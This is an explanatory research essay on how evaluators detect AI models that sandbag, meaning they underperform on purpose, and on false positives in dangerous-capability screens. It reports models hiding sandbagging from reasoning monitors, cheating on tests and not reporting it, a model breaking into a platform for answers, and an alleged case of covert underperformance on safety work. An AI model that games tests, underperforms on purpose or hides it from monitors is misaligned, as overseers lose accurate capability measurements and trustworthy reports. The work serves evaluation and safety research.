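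For a dangerous capability screen, removing deliberate underperformance may be enough. The developer can train every model on the task and use the higher score, without knowing why the original score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the near term, but they still want better detection because a developer needs to know whether its models are deceiving it and whether its elicitation is working.

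This training may not work on other sandbagging models. The red team trained both sandbaggers from the same original model, and a password lock may be easier to remove than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning. The tasks also had clear right answers, and this kind of training isn't available where nobody can write a correct demonstration, as in open-ended research. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests improved neither sandbagger, although it had worked on some password-locked models in earlier studies.

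In phase one of the game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and cleared none of three benign models, which gives a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 0%. But one success out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 1% and 99%. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates because they had only ten models, including those in the trial game, and a single blue team, which couldn't repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. The red team also chose the models and tasks to be difficult, so the models aren't representative of those a developer is likely to meet.

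A larger sample would make the rates more precise, but only for sandbaggers like those in the sample. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector can work well against a fixed sandbagging model but fail once the model's builders adapt it.

### Can a developer rely on training?

In the Redwood Research essay on bounding adversaries, Joshua Clymer also asks when a developer can conclude that a model is not holding back. The stand-in is now a modified version of the model itself, which should do at least as well on the dangerous task as the original might in real use. The cheaper way to get one is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has trained to follow harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. Clymer breaks the case for this into three claims:

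1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. Clymer's examples are sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, and imitating what a person would do when another approach would work better.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. An aversion to harm, for instance, would probably show up during this training if it included some harmful tasks, and the training would then act against it.
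3. The behaviours that remain are unlikely. The main one is sandbagging on only a few important tests, which might never show up in helpful-only training.

A developer could support claim 3 by showing that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, as an honest model would. When Clymer wrote the essay, the best evidence was that models were barely capable of this kind of deception, which is no longer true of the best models. Clymer acknowledges that trends are weak evidence about capabilities that develop unpredictably, and Cedar shows that a sandbagging model's pattern of scores can resemble an honest model's.

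Clymer thinks that a sandbagging model's low scores may stand out if it underperforms on only a few tasks, and that developers trying to improve the model will probably train the behaviour away if it underperforms on many. The auditing game partly supports this. Oak sandbagged on one kind of task, and the blue team became suspicious of it there. Cedar sandbagged broadly and went unnoticed in phase one, but training it on one task usually raised its scores on others.

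If claim 3 is in doubt, the developer can train the model on the dangerous task itself. This requires two further claims:

4. A model that would sandbag on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks, so the training acts against it.
5. Training removes the sandbagging that it acts against.

Claim 4 is safest when the developer draws the training and test tasks at random from one large collection. With few tasks, the training set may miss the sandbagged ones by chance. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on a random five, and the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the training set leaves that task out. Oak had this weakness as a test subject, because training it on reasoning or ordinary programming did not improve its hacking score. A model may also be able to tell a human demonstration from its own writing. It could then learn to continue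 the demonstrations well and still underperform when it writes the whole answer itself.

The first of Claim 5's two parts is that underperformance lowers the model's reward, or raises its error, during training. This fails if the human graders can't recognise better work, or if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do. Even a model weaker than people overall may do best with methods that no person would use. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate the experts could have made them worse.

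The second part is that training then finds and removes the cause. Clymer's reason for optimism is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. Developers can train a model to stop refusing with very few examples, and sandbagging may be as easy to remove. There are several objections:

- Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough for every capability.
- If the model sandbags only rarely, the sandbagging has little effect on its average error, so training may leave it in place. This matters if success on a single task would be dangerous.
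- A model might acquire an ability that its developers don't know how to train directly, such as learning on the job for a month, and they might then be unable to train it to show that ability.
- Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually does. A model that never tries a promising approach gives the training nothing to reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking.

Clymer thinks developers could often deal with exploration hacking by telling the model which approach to try and checking that it does so competently. Gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes it, is a more speculative worry and would probably require very advanced abilities.

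Researchers can study how well training works with model organisms, which are models trained to show a known behaviour. The auditing game is good evidence for claim 5 when the training and test tasks are of the same kind, and evidence against relying on claim 4 when they are not. But researchers built all these models to underperform, so natural sandbagging may work differently. Researchers also cannot run such a test for a capability they have no way of observing.

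### Scores below chance

Psychologists use forced-choice tests on patients who may be feigning memory loss or another impairment. The patient has to pick one of a fixed number of answers to every question. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of 50 two-option questions right by guessing. The chance of guessing 15 or fewer correctly is 0.3%, so a patient who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

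A score far below chance is strong evidence of feigning. Most people who feign don't score that low, however, so a score at chance is poor evidence of honesty. The method has high specificity but low sensitivity, so clinicians combine several tests.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the method on three small language models: Qwen‑2.5‑7B, Llama‑3‑8B and Phi‑3.5‑mini. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give a score of 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

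The models did not underperform in the way the test assumes. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform and gave the same answers as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama did comply, but mainly by shifting its choices to options E and F, regardless of which answer was correct. As a result, its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

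When told to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. So they knew enough to avoid right answers, but a general instruction to underperform didn't lead them to use that knowledge. Llama stayed above 10% even with the specific instruction.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) moved the answer options to different positions. Llama still chose E about half the time. It scored 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. An unusual preference for certain positions could be an easy-to-check warning sign. However, only one model showed it, the false alarm rate for models that aren't underperforming on purpose is unknown, and a more capable model could underperform without it.

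The below-chance test has a similar weakness at any model size. A model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, can underperform without scoring below chance. The test could catch a model that sandbags clumsily, but its worst-case sensitivity is close to zero.

### Prompted and spontaneous sandbagging in 2026

Cedar and Oak sandbagged because researchers trained them to. Testers can also instruct a model to sandbag, which shows whether it can sandbag but not whether it would do so on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a test on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When told to sandbag, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%.

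Astra hid its sandbagging better than Sol did. When the testers also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11% of Astra's. The monitor's sensitivity with Sol therefore did not predict its sensitivity with Astra. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which reads the whole record of a task, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions, even when the models had not been told to hide it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

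Monitors also have less written reasoning to read than before. AISI estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Tests that require working code can't be counted on to prevent sandbagging by newer models, though they once seemed more robust. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that stated in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag, then wrote correct code anyway. Similarly, GPT‑5.6 Sol did not sandbag on OpenAI's software benchmark even when told to. GPT‑6 Astra did sandbag when told to, and the monitor of its reasoning caught none of the cases in which it was also told to hide the sandbagging.

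There is less evidence on spontaneous sandbagging, which nobody has requested or trained, and some of it is contradictory. Anthropic says its monitoring found no sandbagging in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence that there was none, unless the monitoring is known to be good at catching sandbagging.

AISI found no case in which GPT‑6 Astra sabotaged safety research at a simulated AI company, but cautioned that models may behave differently outside simulations. Two months after the model's release, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that it had silently underperformed on such research, harming real safety work. If so, the simulated test missed a problem that appeared in actual use. However, a model that holds back on research tasks may not do so on dangerous capability tests.

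### Awareness of being tested

A model must recognise when it is being tested to sandbag selectively without being told to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and several measurements suggest that it is increasing. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of it in the written reasoning of GPT‑6 Astra in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and found evaluation awareness in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The older GPT‑5.5 showed it in 28% of samples at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time to test, a low rate of misbehaviour provided little evidence about Astra's alignment. Anthropic also reports significantly more mentions of being tested from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models.

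A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and Anthropic looks for this in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%.

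These percentages are not rates of sandbagging, because a model that recognises a test may try just as hard, or harder. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly for a different behaviour, cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced it only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This comparison used one environment, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Because the experiment concerns cheating, it isn't evidence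 that Fable 5.2 hides capabilities, but testers could use the same design for capabilities by running a dangerous task with and without signs of a test and comparing the scores.

Some developers have tried to rule out sandbagging by showing that a model couldn't do it. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and find ways around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully in real use, and it applies this argument to the latest Gemini models at the time. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do, but a capable model might sandbag on these tests too. OpenAI can't use the argument for GPT‑6 Astra, because that model has already sandbagged covertly when told to.

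## When elicitation adds the capability it looks for

Sandbagging can make a capable model look incapable. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and call a model capable when it isn't, even after watching it succeed. A success in the laboratory is a false positive if the feared actor could not get the same result from the same model. The success may have depended on luck, a leaked answer, a scoring loophole, the tester's help, or training that taught the model the skill.

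### Luck

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a scale for how easily a model could pass a task by guessing. A guessing rate below 10% counts as a minimal problem, but even that can be too high for a screen. If each guess has a 5% chance of success, a screen that allows ten attempts and flags a model for any success will flag about 40% of the models that lack the capability.

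Hacking challenges usually avoid this problem by asking for a long secret string. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that all 14 models it examined tried to guess the string on at least one of 40 challenges, but none guessed correctly.

When a model could pass by guessing, the tester can ask two versions of a question that need different answers. If the model can't tell the versions apart and gives the correct answer to the first with probability λ, it gives the correct answer to the second with probability at most 1 − λ, so it gets both right at most a quarter of the time. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) extends this to m independent rounds, where the chance of getting everything right is at most 1 in 4ᵐ, or less than 1 in 1,000 after five rounds.

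A rare success that isn't a guess can still matter if the feared actor can afford enough attempts.

### Leaked answers and exploited scoring

CAISI also found models that passed tests without doing the task. On three occasions GPT‑5 solved a hacking challenge by finding a published solution online. In another test, GPT‑4o had to use a known software flaw to trap a server in an infinite loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a pass. Flooding a server is a real attack, but it takes much less skill than the one the task required.

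How evaluators score runs with cheating can largely determine the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that GPT‑5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Other models have cheated too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

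Counting every run in which the model cheated as a failure prevents false positives, but it can create false negatives, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. For a screening test, it is safer to close the loophole and run the task again.

But the tester has to notice the cheating first. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested attempted to cheat on hacking tasks. The models didn't reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes any capability result.

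Sometimes cheating on a test demonstrates the dangerous capability. When OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to get answers to a hacking test, the break-in was strong evidence that they could hack, even though the answers they got were no evidence that they could solve the test.

### Help from the tester

A tester who tells a model which of 1,000 files contains a security flaw has done part of the task. The hint supplies about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and finding the file may have been the hardest step. If the model then succeeds, the result is a true positive when the feared actor is an expert who could give the same hint, but it may be a false positive when the actor is a novice.

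This affects the version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues trained for hacking, which solved none of the simulated networks without hints. A success with hints would show what the model could do for someone who already knew part of the route.

Evaluators can test whether a hint supplied the capability by giving the same hint to a weaker model, or to a novice working without a model. If they succeed about as often as the original model, the hint probably supplied most of the capability.

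### Eliciting and teaching

Training data can give a model far more help than a prompt can. *The Elicitation Game*, which tested elicitation techniques on password-locked models, recommends fine-tuning as the most trustworthy technique, but fine-tuning can also teach a model new capabilities. In the essay on bounding adversaries, Redwood Research says that even GPT‑2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Success after such training would be weak evidence of what the model could do before.

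Training on tasks that differ from the test tasks reduces the risk of teaching the skill, but it may leave sandbagging on the test in place, as Oak showed.

Harding and Sharadin suggested that if very little training brings out an ability, the model probably had it already. Making this precise requires a measure of how much a model has learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Excess description length (EDL) is the amount of information that training writes into a model and that helps it with new examples.

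The calculation starts from the model's surprise at a correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. An answer with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise, and an answer the model was certain of carries none. The tester records the surprise at each training answer just before the model trains on it. After training, the tester measures the finished model's average surprise on new examples of the same task. Then

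- EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the surprise at the i-th training answer, n is the number of training examples, and L is the finished model's average surprise on new ones.

Suppose Alice wants to send the training answers to Bob, who has the questions and an identical copy of the model. If both train their copies on each answer as it arrives, the sum is the number of bits Alice has to send. Sending the same number of new answers with the finished model would take n × L bits. The difference is what the model has learned about the task in general.

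One of Donoway and colleagues' toy models shows why elicitation can require so little information. A model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already add, but the question doesn't indicate which kind of reply the tester wants. Suppose the model gives equal probability to eight ways of responding, each giving a different reply to the first question. The first training answer then carries 3 bits of surprise and rules out seven of the eight. Later answers carry no surprise, so L is zero. After 20 examples, EDL = 3 − 20 × 0 = 3 bits.

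In another of their toy models, the answers are random, with eight equally likely options. The 100 training answers carry about 300 bits of surprise in total. After training, new answers still carry 3 bits each, so EDL = 300 − 100 × 3 = 0. The model may have memorised all 100 answers, but it has learned nothing that helps it predict new ones.

As their example of teaching, Donoway and colleagues use a task with many separate parts. Suppose it consists of 100 unrelated facts, each with eight equally likely answers, and the model knows none of them. A tester who draws facts at random needs about 519 examples on average to cover them all. Repeated facts add nothing to EDL because the model has already learned them, so EDL ends at 300 bits, a hundred times as much as in the addition example.

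Donoway and colleagues also expect EDL per example to fall throughout training that elicits a capability, whereas it may rise for a while when training teaches one. In the addition example, it falls from 3 bits after one example to 0.15 after 20. With the 100 facts, it is only 0.03 bits after one example, because knowing one fact doesn't help with the other 99, but it rises to about 0.8 after 100 examples. Donoway and colleagues warn that EDL per example can fall early even when training teaches a capability, if the model is also learning a new answer format, so testers should score only the answer itself.

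### Is there a usable cut-off?

Experiments suggest that elicitation often requires training very few of a model's parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. These are tiny fractions of a model with billions of parameters, so most of the capability that appeared after training was probably there already. The paper describes the result only as "a potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

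*Bits That Count*, a follow-up at the 2026 ICML conference, used EDL to compare elicitation with teaching. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single training example was enough. Donoway and colleagues also report evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

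Training a small set of parameters instead of the whole model provides the closest thing to a numerical cut-off. This works about as well as full fine-tuning until the parameters have to hold too much information. Donoway and colleagues put the limit at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. With 10,000 trained parameters, that is 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 for teaching.

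These figures don't yet give testers a usable cut-off. They describe when a training method starts to fail, and a model that knows half of a skill could fall anywhere between them. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the limits and their exact values remain open questions. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so two testers using different learning rates could get different values for the same model and data. The theory covers only supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers, and doesn't yet cover the reinforcement learning that Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss.

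Comparisons may be more useful than a fixed number. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden behaviours rather than capabilities, but faced a similar problem. One of their models, Qwen3.6‑35B‑A3B, sometimes pretends to have run code. They trained it on examples of this and, separately, on examples of lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in it.

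When they updated only 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for pretending to run code and 0% for the other two behaviours. The model learned nothing if they trained too few parameters, and training all of them removed the difference between the behaviours. The best fraction was 3% to 10% for most of the models in their first experiment, but Gemma, which tends to express distress, needed 15% to 25% to stand out from two other models.

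A tester could apply this design to capabilities by measuring how much information a model needs to reach the threshold on the dangerous task, and comparing that with how much it needs for a skill it certainly has and for one it certainly lacks. This would show which of the two the dangerous task resembles more, but there would still be no sharp boundary between having a capability and lacking it.

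### When no non-cases remain

Specificity stops making sense without some limit on training. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 11 of the 40 pairs of a model and a risk domain, and 14 of the 40 were capable under the stronger reference. Suppose the developer keeps adding training to the reference but leaves the screen unchanged.

| Training in the reference | Capable pairs | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity | Non-cases | Of these, cleared | Specificity |
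|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 8 | 57% | 26 | 23 | 88% |
| A little | 24 | 10 | 42% | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| A lot | 38 | 11 | 29% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Unlimited | 40 | 11 | 28% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Specificity appears to improve only because false alarms turn into true cases. If two non-cases remain, an observed specificity of 100% is weak evidence, because a screen with a true specificity of 22% would clear both 5% of the time. If none remain, specificity is undefined. Every pair is then capable before any screening, so the positive predictive value is 100% and a flag gives the developer no information.

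This limit is plausible, since training improved even benign models in the auditing games. The Brugada test would become useless in the same way if the ajmaline dose were high enough to produce the Type 1 pattern in everyone.

### Skills that the feared actor can teach

One could object that the distinction between eliciting and teaching doesn't matter for safety. If a terrorist can train a model to be dangerous, the model is dangerous whether or not it had the skill at the start.

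A developer who publishes a model's weights should count a taught skill as a true positive if the actor it is worried about has the data, computing power and expertise to teach it. EDL is only a rough guide to how hard the skill would be to teach. An actor might teach the 300 bits in the example in an afternoon if the facts were on a public website, while someone who can't write a correct demonstration might be unable to produce a single 3-bit example.

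But the actor may not have the tester's data. If a developer's own biologists write the demonstrations, success after training may reflect knowledge that the actor lacks. An actor who has such demonstrations may not need this model. The developer can check whether the new model is needed by training an older, freely available model on the same data. If the older model does equally well, the skill is real and dangerous, but releasing the new model adds little to the danger.

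The distinction matters most when the actor can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. If a few bits of training brought out the skill, a clever prompt or a worked example inside one might do the same, but a prompt is much less likely to be enough if the skill took thousands of bits to teach. Donoway and colleagues similarly argue that actors with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while the information needed to teach a new one forms a higher and more predictable barrier. When the actor can only send prompts, the developer should therefore treat success after very little training as a warning and success after extensive teaching as a probable false positive.

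### What a failure is worth

Elicitation that makes almost any model succeed also affects how to interpret a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an elicitation procedure by two rates. The rate q₁ is the probability that one trial elicits the harmful output from a dangerous model, and q₀ is the same probability for an acceptable model. If each trial is a test, q₁ is its sensitivity and q₀ is one minus its specificity. When n independent trials all fail,

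- likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, using the absolute value of the ratio's base-2 logarithm. Each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed trials | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | none |

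If elicitation succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it succeeds on 90% of both, a failure doesn't change those odds. Readers therefore need a red team's success rate on acceptable models as well as on dangerous ones.

A procedure that rarely elicits harm from either a dangerous model or an acceptable one needs many more trials. If each prompt in a fixed list elicits harm 0.1% of the time from the dangerous model and 0.05% from the acceptable one, it takes about 4,400 failures to match the 3.17 bits.

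A failure can still be informative when q₀ is high. Suppose intensive training makes 99.9% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones succeed. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, which is very strong evidence that the model is acceptable. A success has a ratio of 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11, which is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous. Used as a screen, this procedure would rarely miss a dangerous model, but it would send nine in ten acceptable ones on to the full assessment.

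The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires restarting the procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Even then, the trials aren't independent if the model sandbags whenever it recognises the test.

Measuring q₁ requires a model known to be capable, and if the model under test sandbags more than that one, the measured rate will be too high. Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable. An upper bound on q₀ is enough for a cautious estimate, since a higher q₀ makes a failure to elicit the capability weaker evidence that the model is acceptable. But if unlimited training counts as elicitation, no model is acceptable, so q₀ can't be measured.

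## Estimating the sensitivity of an AI screen

A developer that fully assesses only the models its screen flags won't find the capable models that the screen missed. Suppose it screens 200 pairs of a model and a risk domain, the screen flags 30, and the full assessment finds a dangerous capability in 24 of them. The screen flagged every capable pair the developer knows about, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%, no matter how many of the 170 cleared pairs are also capable.

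Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive test get the reference standard, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them, and notes that investigators are often unaware of it.

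### Auditing cleared pairs

The remedy is to give the full assessment to a random sample of the cleared pairs as well. If the developer audits 34 of the 170 and finds 2 capable, then

- estimated misses = 170 × 2/34 = 10
- estimated sensitivity = 24 / (24 + 10) = 71%

The estimate depends on a very small number of pairs:

| Capable pairs found in the audit | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
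|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 71% |
| 3 | 15 | 62% |

The exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 44% to 92%, because finding 2 capable pairs in the audit is compatible with there being anywhere from 2 to 31 among the 170. If the developer instead audited 85 pairs and found 5 capable, the estimate would still be 71%, but the interval would narrow to between 57% and 83%.

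An audit that finds no capable pairs gives only limited assurance that the screen is sensitive. If 12 of the 170 cleared pairs were capable, sensitivity would be 67%, and an audit of 34 would miss all 12 about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, the developer would have to audit 107 of the cleared pairs and find none capable. Together with the 30 flagged pairs, that makes 137 full assessments out of a possible 200, which removes most of the saving that justified the screen.

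Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same problem in medicine. In their example, doctors screen 500 patients for cancer and biopsy most of those with abnormal scans, but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. Five of the 40 have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 91%, and correcting for the missing biopsies gives 57%. If 2 of the 40 had cancer, the corrected figure would be 77%, and if only 1 did, it would be 87%, so one biopsy result can move the estimate by ten percentage points in a study of 500 people.

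They also found this instability in published work. A study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. The estimate from a study of heart scans, which found 32 missed cases, was much more stable. It would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40. The stability of the estimate depends on how many misses the researchers find, and a good screen leaves few to find. An AI developer could pool its audits over several years to collect more misses, but it would then be averaging over several generations of models.

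The calculation also requires the developer to choose the audited pairs at random. Auditing the cleared pairs that most worry the developer is a sensible way to catch misses, but it can make the sensitivity estimate too low. If the 34 audited pairs were the most suspicious of the 170, the other 136 might contain no capable pairs at all, and sensitivity would be 92% instead of 71%. A developer can still audit high-scoring pairs more heavily if it fixes each pair's chance of selection beforehand and weights the results accordingly. A capable pair that had a one in two chance of selection then counts as two misses, and one with a one in ten chance counts as ten.

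The audited pairs need the same full assessment as the flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the gold-standard X-ray examination, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74. When positive results get the better reference test and negative results get another one, both sensitivity and specificity come out too high. An AI developer would make this mistake by giving flagged pairs a month of expert attention and audited pairs a few days. The experts would then overlook some of the misses that the audit was supposed to count.

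### Misses that both tests share

Even a perfect audit measures sensitivity only against the full assessment, which may itself miss capable models. Suppose the full assessment would find 34 capable pairs among the 200, as the audit suggests, but would miss another 8 that are capable under the reference elicitation. The effect on the sensitivity estimate depends on whether the screen also misses those 8.

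| | Unrelated misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capable pairs the full assessment would find | 34 | 34 |
| Of these, flagged by the screen | 24 | 24 |
| Capable pairs the full assessment would miss | 8 | 8 |
| Of these, flagged by the screen | 6 | 0 |
| Sensitivity measured against the full assessment | 71% | 71% |
| True sensitivity | 71% | 57% |

In both cases, the developer sees 30 flagged pairs, of which the full assessment confirms 24. If the misses are unrelated, the 6 unconfirmed pairs are capable and only look like false alarms, so the estimate of sensitivity is right but the estimate of specificity is too low. If the misses are shared, the 6 pairs really are false alarms, and the estimate of sensitivity is 14 percentage points too high.

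*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* has a more extreme example, in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% is judged against a reference test that detects only half of all cases. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the measured sensitivity is 80%. It rises to 96% if their results have a moderate correlation of 0.4 in infected patients. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, however, a test commonly looks worse than it is when its errors are unrelated to those of the reference test, and can look better when they are strongly related.

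An AI screen and a full assessment are likely to miss many of the same dangerous capabilities. They often use similar prompts and tools, and a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the other.

Statistical corrections offer limited help. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several in simulations, and all performed poorly when the test and the reference made related errors. Latent class modelling treats the truth as unknown and infers each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that these estimates are biased if the model wrongly assumes independent errors, though still much better than estimates that treat an imperfect test as a gold standard. The paper recommends allowing for related errors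 even when researchers aren't sure there are any. But no such model can identify a capable pair that every test missed.

The developer can at least calculate a lower limit. If the full assessment raises no false alarms, then

- true sensitivity ≥ sensitivity measured against the full assessment × sensitivity of the full assessment

In the table, the full assessment finds 34 of 42 capable pairs, or 81%. Multiplying 71% by 81% gives 57%, the true sensitivity when the misses are shared. To use this formula, the developer needs to know how often the full assessment fails, which requires models whose capability the developer can establish in some other way.

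### Models with a planted capability

Password-locked models can be used to estimate a screen's sensitivity. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. In programming, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model answered like a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tested which methods brought out the hidden capability without the password.

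They tried this on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little.

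The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed well below the level reached with the password, no matter how many were used. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it worked only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. It failed on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model so weak that there were almost no successes to reward.

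A developer could measure a screen's sensitivity in this way by locking 60 models and screening them without the password. If the screen flagged 51, its sensitivity to these models would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 93%. This interval is much narrower than the one from the audit because the developer can make more true cases. However, it assumes that the 60 results are independent. If the developer made all 60 models from three original models, the results provide less information than 60 independent results would.

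### *The Elicitation Game* and harder locks

*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, used locked models to compare prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. An ordinary password lock trains a model to change what it writes when the password is absent. The paper also introduced a model organism that is harder to unlock, made by adding circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity to differ as well.

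On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the hidden capability and steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked. Later work with the released models complicates this ranking. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested four of them, made from two versions of a Mistral model: the base model and one trained to follow instructions. These were their scores without the password:

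| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
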